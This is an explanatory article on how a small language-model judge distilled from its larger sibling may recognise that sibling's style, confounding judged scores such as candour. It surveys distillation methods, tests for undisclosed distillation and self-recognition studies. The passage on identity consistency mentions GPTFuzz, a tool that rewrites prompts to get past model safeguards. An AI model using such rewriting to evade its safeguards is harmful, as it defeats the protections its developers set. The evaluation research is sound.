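# When a Small AI Model Recognises Its Larger Sibling's Style: Training-Data Overlap as a Confound

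## What does it show when a small model recognises its larger sibling's style?

A language model judge is a language model that scores, compares or attributes texts, usually in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive for tests with thousands of answers. One known weakness is that its verdict can depend on who wrote a text as well as on how good the text is. This can mislead researchers when a small model judges answers from a larger model by the same developer and was trained partly on that larger model's output. The small model may pick out the larger one's answers because it was trained on text in that style, and a researcher may mistake that recognition for evidence about something else, such as the honesty of the answers.

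### Judges, families, style and exposure

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes pairwise judging, in which the judge receives a question and two anonymous answers and picks the better one. Other judges score a single text or name its likely source. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran 10 models as judges on rating and fact-checking tasks with different prompts and scales, and found that the choice of judge was the main source of variation in the verdicts. They note that researchers typically make this choice by intuition.

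A *family* is a group of models from one developer that share a name, a training recipe and usually much of their data. Developers often release a family in several sizes, and a judge's *larger sibling* is a bigger model from its own family. Judges sometimes assess models from their own family. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for testing models against particular applications, advises using a judge from another family when comparing models from different vendors. But its own chatbot test used a judge from the same family as one of the compared models, and it lists this as a limitation.

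*Style* here means the regularities of wording, syntax, formatting and structure that help identify a text's source. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* compares them to human writers' habits of favouring certain words or sentence structures. Removing the authors' names from a pair of answers does not remove these regularities.

*Exposure* is training on text that the larger sibling produced, or on the sibling's token probabilities. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token.) A judge is *exposed* if it has had such training and *unexposed* otherwise. Developers do this deliberately in *distillation*, where they train one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher.

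Whether a model has trained on another model's text is a separate question from whether the two belong to the same family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "inheritance", which includes training one model on another's outputs, separately from membership of a common family. A small model may never have trained on its larger sibling's text, while a model from a different developer may have trained on a great deal of it. Preference leakage itself is a related problem involving three models: a generator writes training data, a student learns from that data, and a judge related to the generator gives the student inflated scores. There, the model that learned from another's text is the student being judged, whereas in the case of a small judge and its larger sibling, it is the judge.

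Recognition also has two senses. *Explicit recognition* is correctly stating who wrote a text. *Implicit recognition* is a difference in the judge's internal or output probabilities between texts from different sources, whether or not the judge can name either source. The difference may be in *familiarity*, the judge's mean log-probability per token, which is closer to zero for text the judge finds more predictable. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) also distinguishes recognition from preference and points out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. A judge that fails to name its sibling when asked may therefore still favour the sibling's answers.

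### The candour example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer's large model is candid, meaning that it volunteers unwelcome facts and admits doubt. The researcher collects pairs of answers to the same questions, one from the large model and one from a rival developer's model, and asks a small model to judge which answer in each pair is more candid. The small model is from the same family as the large one, and its training data included many of the large model's answers. It picks the large model's answer in 80% of pairs, and the researcher concludes that the large model is candid.

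Candour is the *measured property* here, the one the evaluation is meant to detect, and recognition may have contaminated its score. Psychologists would call this a question of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it intends to measure. A good test of mathematical skill should agree closely with other tests of mathematical skill, and less closely with a geography quiz. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two requirements *convergent* and *discriminant* validity. If the small judge also picked its sibling in 80% of pairs when asked which answer was more creative, or more cautious, its verdicts on candour would fail the discriminant requirement.

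The problem also arises when recognition is the result being reported. The researcher shows the small model a mixed set of texts and asks which ones the large model wrote. The small model answers correctly far more often than chance, and the researcher infers that the large model has a distinctive character, with stable dispositions strong enough for even a small model to recognise.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar but sounder inference. It sampled responses to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, trained a classifier on examples from all five, and took the classifier's high accuracy as a sign that each model has idiosyncrasies. That inference holds because no classifier could succeed if the outputs were alike. A small model exposed to its larger sibling's outputs in training differs from that classifier, because its training may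 have favoured one of the sources it has to tell apart. "Character" is also a much larger claim than "idiosyncrasy", since the small model could be picking up a habit such as ending with bullet points.

### How style reaches the verdict

A judge can pick the large model's answer for its candour, the property being measured, if that answer admits a doubt that the rival's answer glosses over. Style can also affect the verdict, through vocabulary, headings or sentence rhythm that have no bearing on candour. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) includes both influences in a statistical model of judging, in which scores depend on true quality and on confounders such as verbosity, stylistic preferences and artefacts of training.

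In the simplest definition, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them move together. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, illustrate this with an imaginary study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealthier and better educated people tend to own more bookshelves and to get better dental care, so the two are linked even though bookshelves have no effect on gums. In the candour example, the model that writes the answers is the common cause, because it determines both their style and their degree of candour. If the large model is candid, verdicts based on style alone will line up with candour. If it is evasive, the same verdicts will make it seem candid when it isn't.

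Exposure strengthens style's effect on the verdict, so phrasing that would not sway an unexposed judge sways an exposed one. It does not make the large model's answers candid or give them their style. Epidemiologists call this strengthening *effect modification*. *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* (Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow, 2022) gives the example of a gene that changes how well a drug works by speeding up or slowing down the body's breakdown of it. The paper also notes that a conventional causal diagram, with one arrow from the drug to the disease and another from the gene, does not show that the gene alters the drug's effect. A researcher who lists everything that could influence a verdict can overlook exposure for the same reason. Strictly, style is the confounder, and exposure determines how much it confounds. In the looser sense common in machine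 learning, exposure is also a confound because it is a rival explanation that the experiment has not ruled out.

### Four explanations of the 80%

A small model that prefers its larger sibling's answers may be right, since larger models often write better ones. The sibling may, for example, be more candid than its rival. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) defines *family preference* as the support a judge gives to texts from its own family beyond what their quality justifies. A strong model's high win rate therefore does not by itself show family preference, even when the judge belongs to the same family.

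Exposure to the large model's answers during training would also produce this figure. That training raised the probabilities that the small model assigns to similar phrasing, and as a judge it favours text it finds predictable. If this explanation is right, the word "candid" in the instruction has little effect, and the judge would have picked much the same answers under a different instruction.

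Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages and human-written example answers, under the same training recipe, even if neither trained on the other's text. According to Li and colleagues, a common architecture and overlapping data give members of a family correlated preferences. The small model would then find its sibling's answers familiar because it would have written something similar itself. Removing all of the large model's output from the small model's training data would eliminate exposure but not this resemblance.

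The answers may also carry cues that any reader would notice. The large model might open half its answers with "to be honest", which every judge, human or machine, takes for candour, or it might use a layout that anyone who has used the model would recognise. A model does not have to be related to a source to recognise it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest current models can usually name the laboratory behind a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, even when that laboratory is a competitor. Such models have probably seen plenty of AI-written text in their own training, though, which may have helped them.

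Several of these can be true at once. The large model might be slightly more candid than its rival and also have a catchphrase, and exposure might double the catchphrase's effect on this judge.

### How much the 80% is worth as evidence

A result supports one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the rule and its measure: the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities. For a single pair in the candour example, the ratio is

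P(judge picks the sibling, if the sibling is candid) ÷ P(judge picks the sibling, if it is not).

Suppose the small judge would pick its sibling 80% of the time if the sibling were candid and, because of exposure, 75% of the time if the sibling were no more candid than its rival. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these rates, 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean no evidence, so the judge's pick is only weak evidence that the sibling is candid.

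*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives a medical example of a useful ratio. In it, 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of healthy people reach a certain blood sugar level, so the ratio is 12. If 10% of a population has diabetes, a positive result raises a person's probability of having it to 57%. A ratio of 1.07 would raise it to 10.6%. The rough scale for diagnostic tests in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classes any ratio between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase.

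The researcher's conclusion seemed stronger than this because it relied on an unstated baseline. Reading 80% as a sign of candour makes sense if a model with no special candour would win about half the pairs, but that is in dispute when the judge trained on the winner's answers. To interpret the score, the researcher has to assume that style has little influence on the judge, and the score cannot justify that assumption. The same problem arises when the result is recognition. If a judge trained on its sibling's answers would identify the sibling's texts almost as often whether or not the sibling had a distinctive character, then identifying them is hardly evidence of character.

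Collecting more pairs can strengthen the evidence, but how much depends on the rate without candour. Each pick of the sibling has a ratio of 1.07, each pick of the rival has a ratio of 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, and the ratios multiply over independent pairs. A split of 80 to 20 therefore gives a combined ratio of about 2 over 100 pairs and about 1,100 over 1,000 pairs. The second would be strong evidence, but these figures hold only if the researcher knows that the rate without candour is exactly 75%. If exposure has a slightly stronger effect than supposed and that rate is 80%, every pick has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio stays at 1 however many pairs are collected. If the rate is 50%, the 100 pairs alone give a ratio above 200 million.

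The hypothesis that the sibling is not especially candid doesn't predict a particular rate, because the rate depends on how strongly style influences this judge. Statisticians call such a hypothesis *composite*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some statisticians, called likelihoodists, refuse to assign it a likelihood, because the likelihood would depend on how much weight one gave each possible rate. Testing more pairs would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't show what causes it.

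Adding more judges runs into a similar limit. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) consider a panel whose scores follow x = uq + vc, where q is the quality of a text, c is a nuisance factor such as formatting, and u and v record how strongly each judge responds to q and c. They prove that when q and c are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and the scores contain no noise, one can rotate u and v into each other without changing the distribution of the scores. Even unlimited scores then cannot reveal which direction is quality, so some information has to come from outside them. Awuni and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they adjusted for answer quality using estimates from the same panel whose bias they were auditing. They acknowledged that such a control can be circular, and added blind human verdicts as an independent check.

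### When exposure is part of the answer

A judge's exposure to the large model's text in training is a confound when we draw conclusions about more than that judge. If the only question is whether this judge can identify the source, its training is part of the reason it can, and there is nothing to correct for. A developer who wants a cheap detector for the large model's text might train a small model on that text for this purpose, and removing the exposure would mean testing a different detector.

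Suppose a researcher hides which model wrote each answer and wants to know whether the blinding worked. If the small judge can tell which answer came from its sibling, the blinding has failed for that judge, regardless of how it acquired the ability. But success by one judge with particular training is not enough to support claims about what other judges could do, or about the character of the model that wrote the text.

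## How does the larger model's output enter the smaller model's training?

Whether a small judge is exposed depends on how its developer trained it. Some training methods give the small model a larger model's text to imitate, while others pass on only the larger model's token probabilities, or only its judgments about which answer is better. Those judgments alone do not count as exposure in the sense defined above, though they can still affect which answers the small model prefers.

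### The routes

In ordinary training, a language model reads a document and learns to give a high probability to each token that comes next. A developer can replace that single correct token with a teacher's whole list of guesses. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of small open models, Google DeepMind gives the quantity that the student learns to minimise as

−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

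where c is the text so far, the sum runs over possible next tokens x, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The results were mixed", and for the last word the teacher gives "mixed" 50%, "nuanced" 30% and "poor" 20%. The student learns to expect "nuanced" nearly a third of the time, although the word is not on the page. It can acquire the teacher's fondness for a word without reading a single sentence that the teacher wrote.

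Fine-tuning on written answers is simpler. The larger model answers a set of prompts, and the developer trains the small model to reproduce those answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this *hard distillation* and gives its loss as −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the small model assigns to answer y after prompt x. The small model's familiarity with an answer is this loss divided by the number of tokens in the answer, with the sign reversed. Training to reduce the loss therefore directly raises familiarity, at least for the answers in the training set.

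In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) describes a version that needs only the two models' log-probabilities for the tokens the student wrote. Training lowers the average of log(P_S / P_T), where P_S and P_T are the probabilities that the student and teacher give each token. If the student gave "However" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.04, the term is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to use the word in that position. The student's writing becomes more like the teacher's even though the student sees none of the teacher's writing.

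A developer's choice among these methods depends on its access to the teacher. Matching the teacher's full probabilities requires its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes that many closed models' interfaces do not expose logits. A company that trains on a competitor's closed model may therefore have only that model's written answers. A company that trains on its own larger model can use all three methods, so a smaller model can receive more detailed information from a teacher in its own family than from one outside it.

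A developer can also have the larger model write or rewrite documents for the smaller model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. These documents may differ in kind from the text the smaller model later judges. For example, a model trained on its sibling's textbook passages may not recognise its sibling's chat answers.

Preference labels carry much less of the larger model's style than its text does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores the small model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model for Gemma 2 was about ten times the size of the model it scored. A score contains no wording to copy, but a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with bullet points can still train the small model to use them. If the larger model wrote the competing answers as well as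 ranking them, and the developer trains the small model on those answers, the training data includes the larger model's text as well as its labels.

A larger model's text can enter the smaller model's training data through web pages without the developer choosing to include it. People post chatbot answers online, and later web crawls collect them. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone using a large crawl must assume that models wrote an unknown share of it. Their tool scores a collection of texts on its range of vocabulary, its rare phrases, and how closely three small language models agree on the predictability of each document. The tool is meant to work without information about which model wrote the text, so a high score cannot show that a particular sibling wrote it.

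Release and cutoff dates can sometimes rule out the web as a route. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives January 2025 as the cutoff for pre-training data, well before Google released the family. The web pages in that data therefore cannot contain output from the larger Gemma 4 models, though they may contain output from older Google models.

### What developers document

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one of the clearest accounts of how Alibaba's Qwen team distilled six of its smaller models: five with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The team first trained these models on teacher-written answers, both with and without visible reasoning. It then used on-policy distillation, in which each student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B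 as the teacher. A Qwen3-8B judge has therefore learned from both the text and the token probabilities of larger models in its family. But the team does not specify which teacher each student had, so it is unclear whether the 8B model learned from the 235B model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for the small models in the team's later image-and-text family.

Researchers can also create such exposure themselves. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes distilling a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B into the 1.7B and 4B models on mathematics problems, and compares on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The resulting students share a teacher and a family but differ in how they were exposed to the teacher. However, the Qwen team had already distilled both small models before releasing them, so they are not a clean starting point for a study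 of exposure.

Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by distillation, using a larger model's token probabilities, and trained the 27B version from scratch. In a trial with a 2B model and 500 billion tokens of text, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The Gemma 2 report refers to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B", which indicates that the 27B model supplied the probabilities for the 9B. For fine-tuning, Google used answers written mostly by an unnamed larger model, then applied on-policy distillation. It also took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, but left out the chatbots' answers.

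*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next generation, in which Google distilled every size, including the largest, 27B. At each position, Google sampled 256 candidates from a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, favouring those to which the teacher gave higher probabilities, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for that sample. Fine-tuning used another large teacher, which the report does not name. The 4B and 27B models are thus both students, and the report does not present the 27B as the 4B's teacher. A 4B judge may still find the 27B model's answers familiar, because both models learned to imitate a larger one. This case falls between exposure and shared training, which the previous section distinguished.

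The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention distillation or a teacher, but it describes both pre-training and fine-tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, which makes distillation plausible. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes the family as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, the company's closed model. This does not show that Gemma 4 learned from Gemini's answers, because models can share technology without sharing training data.

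A smaller model can also learn from larger models with a different version number. According to the Llama 3.2 model card hosted by NVIDIA, Meta used the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets when pre-training the 1B and 3B models. A researcher who looked for a teacher only among the Llama 3.2 models would miss this. It is less clear how much chat style the smaller models learned. If Meta took the logits from versions it had not yet trained to chat, those logits would carry little of the phrasing and layout of the 70B model's chat answers.

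Meta credited the quality of the two Llama 4 models it released, Scout and Maverick, to distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public details, also lists Behemoth as a teacher that Meta had only previewed. A news summary, *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, lists the details of the distillation as undisclosed. According to *llama 4*, a page of one person's notes on the family, Meta abandoned Behemoth before releasing it. Researchers outside Meta therefore have no Behemoth answers to show to Scout when it acts as a judge.

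Closed model families require the same kind of evidence. *Gemma 2* mentions that Google used distillation for Gemini 1.5, but it doesn't name the teacher or student, and the remark doesn't cover later Gemini Flash models. The family names of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol don't establish exposure to a larger model's output either. Unless the developer states that the small model learned from the larger one, a researcher should record the judge's exposure as unknown.

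The table applies the open families' documents to some pairs that a researcher might use.

| Small judge | Larger sibling | What the developer's account supports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Exposure to text and probabilities from larger Qwen3 models, possibly including this one |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Both are students of larger Qwen3 models |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Exposure to token probabilities; the author of the fine-tuning answers is unnamed |
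| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Both are students of unnamed teachers |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Unknown |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Exposure to token probabilities in pre-training |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick | Both are students of Behemoth |

### Estimating exposure that nobody has disclosed

When a developer has published nothing about a model's training, researchers can look for traces in the model's output. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried two approaches, mostly on models from different companies.

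To measure *response similarity*, they gave each model the same prompts as GPT-4o and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely its answers matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. As a check, they fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three.

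The score does respond to training, although testing a model on the same data it trained on is the easiest possible case. But the highest score apart from the reference model's own, 4.24, went to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which shares the reference model's developer and presumably much of its training data. A small model could score highly against its larger sibling for the same reason, even if it had not trained on the sibling's output.

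The *identity consistency* test checks whether a model can be made to contradict the facts about its own name, maker or location. It uses GPTFuzz, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get past a model's safeguards. In 25% of attempts, DeepSeek-V3's responses identified it as another known model or company. The rate was 7% under a stricter count that excluded prompts already containing identity-related words, so many of the claims may have been repeated from the prompt.

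Chat training changed the results far more. Qwen2.5-7B gave a false identity in 20.8% of attempts before chat training and 0.1% after, probably because chat training taught the model its own name. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a higher degree of distillation in the models without chat training. But the chat version is the earlier model with further training, so it has also learned from any text that the earlier model learned from. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned from another model's output. The test can detect even less within a family, because a small Qwen model that learned from a larger one is correct when it calls itself Qwen.

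In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an old and very small model, on summarising, answering questions and following instructions. Each copy was trained on text from one of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral or Gemma 2 9B. They then tried to identify the teacher from each student's output, and they knew the right answers because they had done the distilling themselves.

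Two obvious methods of identifying a student model's teacher failed. One was to look for the model that assigns high probabilities to the student's text, but Gemma assigned low probabilities to the film-review summaries that its own student wrote. The other was to compare the student's text with each candidate teacher's, but similarity scores separated the true teacher from the others hardly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On one question-answering dataset, two similarity measures both placed the student of Llama 3 8B closer to Llama 3 70B, its teacher's larger sibling, which is an awkward mistake for anyone studying model families.

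Grammar gave a better signal. A *part-of-speech template* is a sequence of word types, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition for "a quiet film about". Wadhwa and colleagues found the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' texts and trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by them. On the students' texts, it identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used n-grams, here sequences of one to four words, reached 44% to 68% and did slightly better than the templates on the instruction-following data. A trained classifier can therefore get some information about the teacher from wording, even though raw scores of overlap in wording are unreliable.

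This method always selects one of the candidate teachers, even if the real teacher is not among them. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that later fine-tuning, several teachers, or teachers that share training data could obscure the signal. Models in the same family usually share training data, so similarity between Qwen3-8B's sentences and Qwen3-235B-A22B's would not by itself establish distillation.

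### When a model claims to be another model

When a model claims to be another model, people often take this as proof that its developer trained it on the other model's answers. Such claims are common. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an online survey, tested 102 models with 32 prompts, such as "What is your name?", in English and Chinese, without the hidden instructions that often tell a model who it is. More than a third named a different model at least once (the survey reports both 36 and 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%.

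Distillation may explain some of this. According to the survey, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Kimi K2.5 does introduce itself as Claude, but the DeepSeek model referred to itself in its reasoning as ChatGPT rather than Claude.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's false names are even harder to explain by distillation. It gave them only on Chinese prompts, calling itself ChatGPT in answer to one and DeepSeek in answer to another. If each name came from a teacher model, Anthropic would have had to train Claude on two competitors' answers and confine the effect to Chinese. The model more likely learned from ordinary text which names tend to follow such questions. The survey suggests a similar cause for early chatbots that called themselves ChatGPT, since their training data held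 few other examples of what an AI assistant was. A commenter adds that some models trained on text from before 2022, and never given a name, call themselves Siri or Alexa, which nobody attributes to distillation.

A model that gives its own name correctly may still have trained on another model's answers, because developers remove training examples that contain the wrong name. Google's filters for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 all delete examples in which the model misidentifies itself. Answers that don't mention a name pass such filters with their style intact, so a small model can learn from many of a larger model's answers without ever claiming to be that model.

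## Does training on a model's text teach another model to recognise it?

Training a student model on a larger model's text makes the student assign measurably higher probabilities to new text from that larger model. But the student may still be unable to say who wrote a text when asked. Most experiments test only one of these two abilities, and few involve a small model and its larger sibling.

### Why the sibling's text becomes more predictable

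Suppose a small model trains on text sampled from a larger model. Training tries to reduce the average loss per token, which is the cross-entropy

H(P_T, P_S) = H(P_T) + KL(P_T ‖ P_S),

where P_T and P_S are the larger and the smaller model's probabilities. The term H(P_T) is the larger model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its own choices. KL(P_T ‖ P_S) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the small model's probabilities differ from the larger one's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Training the small model cannot change the larger one's entropy, so the loss falls only if the divergence falls. Familiarity is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises as the divergence shrinks, up to a ceiling of −H(P_T).

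Say the larger model's entropy is 0.60 nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and training cuts the divergence from 0.25 to 0.20. The small model's familiarity with the larger one's text then rises from −0.85 to −0.80. A gain of 0.05 nats makes a typical token only about 5% more probable, but log-probabilities add up over a text. For an answer of 200 tokens, the log-likelihood ratio is on average

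Σ [log P_S(x_i) − log P_R(x_i)] = 200 × 0.05 = 10 nats,

where x_i is the i-th token, given the ones before it, and P_R comes from a reference model, here the same small model before training. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a ratio of 10 nats means that the answer is 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference.

Individual answers would vary around that average. If the token-level differences were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the total would have a standard deviation of about 7 nats, and roughly 8% of the larger model's answers would score below zero. To tell its sibling's answers from a rival's, the small model needs a gain that is specific to its sibling. But the training may also make other models' answers more predictable, because answers to similar questions share vocabulary and layout. If a rival's text gained 0.04 nats per token, the sibling's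 advantage over 200 tokens would shrink to 2 nats.

### Finding the teacher in the student's probabilities

Student models apply what they learned to new text. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that a teacher and its distilled student assigned to the teacher's sentences. The two models' probabilities differed only slightly more on answers to new questions than on answers from the training set.

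In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains are specific to the teacher. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each time on about 1,000 mathematical answers from one of three teachers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS 120B. They kept the 19 students that improved at mathematics. Two were copies of Llama 3.2 3B trained on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and four were Qwen2.5 models trained on answers from the larger and newer Qwen3-8B. The other 13 had a teacher from another developer.

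The researchers then collected answers to a different set of questions from the three teachers and from Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students. They scored each answer by how much more probable it was under the student than under the same model before fine-tuning, using the log-likelihood ratio above divided by the number of tokens. The true teacher had the highest score for every student. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, 32 training examples were enough to identify any of the three teachers.

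Without the earlier model for comparison, the student's familiarity with a text was a poor guide to its teacher. It identified Llama 3.3 70B in 29% of cases, where guessing would give 25%, and never identified either of the other teachers. Some text is easy for any model to predict, and this can outweigh the effect of training. A small judge has the same problem because it cannot access the probabilities it would have assigned before training on its sibling's text. Training might make the sibling's answer much more familiar, but still less familiar than a rival's plainly worded answer.

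The size of the signal also depended on the teacher. In a harder test, the researchers asked whether a student had learned from any of the candidates, and required the top candidate to lead by a clear margin. They detected all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 120B, two teachers that write out long reasoning before they answer, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. The researchers also tested seven existing models that other developers had trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when it could score R1's reasoning, and of none when it could score only the final answers.

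Judges usually see only final answers, so a small model that learned mostly from its sibling's reasoning may gain little that helps it recognise those answers. But final answers can be enough if the student trained on them. Llama 3.3 70B's students had seen no reasoning, and their teacher still ranked first.

### Why a judge may not use the signal

A researcher can compute a log-likelihood ratio directly from a model's probabilities, but a model prompted to judge authorship has to answer with a word such as "yes" or "A". Ordinary next-token training doesn't reward the model for using how predictable it found a text to say who wrote it.

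Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, examined this gap in a model judging its own text. They showed Llama 3 8B pairs of summaries or continuations, one its own and one by a human or another model, and asked which it had written. In all four datasets, its own text was substantially more predictable to it than the human text. Yet its answers correlated only weakly with predictability (at most 0.16), and often in the wrong direction. It would usually have done better by choosing the more predictable text.

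The chat version could still tell its own writing from human writing. Shown one text at a time, it was right 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% of the time on the four datasets, and all but the 52% were clearly above chance. The base version, which had no chat training, stayed at about 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned during chat training what its own output looks like. That would be a form of learning from exposure, but chat training also teaches a model to answer questions, and the base model may have failed because it lacked that skill.

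The chat model had more difficulty distinguishing its own texts from those of other models. It did this well at first on three datasets, partly because its texts were often longer. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, most or all of this ability disappeared. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity linked to claims of authorship. By strengthening or weakening activity along this direction, they could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text.

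A model's internal activity can contain the information needed to recognise a text even when the text's predictability is no help. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles, then tried to separate each model's summaries from the human ones. One method used the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, and the other used a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The table gives the AUC of each method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

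| Model | Perplexity, article shown | Perplexity, summary only | Internal activity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Predictability was an excellent guide only when the model also saw the article and the instruction that had produced the summary. A judge normally sees the question when comparing two answers, but it may not see the prompts when attributing loose texts. Without the article, Ministral scored 0.32, meaning that it usually found the human summaries more predictable than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that it may have trained on some of those BBC texts, which would have made the human summaries familiar to it.

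The classifier learned from labelled examples, which a prompted judge does not have. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared this kind of classifier with models' own answers. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, none specially trained on the writers' output, judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

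Laubrock scored the models' answers with d′, which is zero when a judge cannot tell human and AI text apart and negative when it ranks them backwards. On newspaper articles, whose AI versions came from GPT-5.4, the base version of Qwen3-8B scored −0.36 and the chat version −1.01. Across the six model families, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. A general bias against answering "AI" cannot explain a negative score, because it would affect both kinds of text equally. On short chat messages, most of the chat models treated long words and a high share of nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in that collection had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

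Reluctance can also hide real recognition when only a model's yes-or-no answers are counted. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged a mix of human chat messages and messages that the two models had written to sound natural. In their yes-or-no answers, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Yet Opus's confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

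*Style, Not Self* (2026) found a similar problem with computer code. Models differed much more in how often they claimed to have written a program than in how accurately they recognised their own. The study showed them one program at a time and asked whether they had written it. GPT-5 did not say yes to any of 1,668 programs, while Grok and Gemini said yes to between 58% and 97%, depending on the test. When each model's own code and other code were given equal weight, accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%.

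### Implicit and explicit recognition of a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied both kinds of recognition in the same model. Their implicit measure was the entropy of the model's next-token predictions as it read a text, which is how unsure the model is about each next token. Unlike familiarity, this uncertainty does not depend on which token actually follows.

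Five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not have lower entropy on the chat version's answers than on other models' answers, so the effect depends on post-training.

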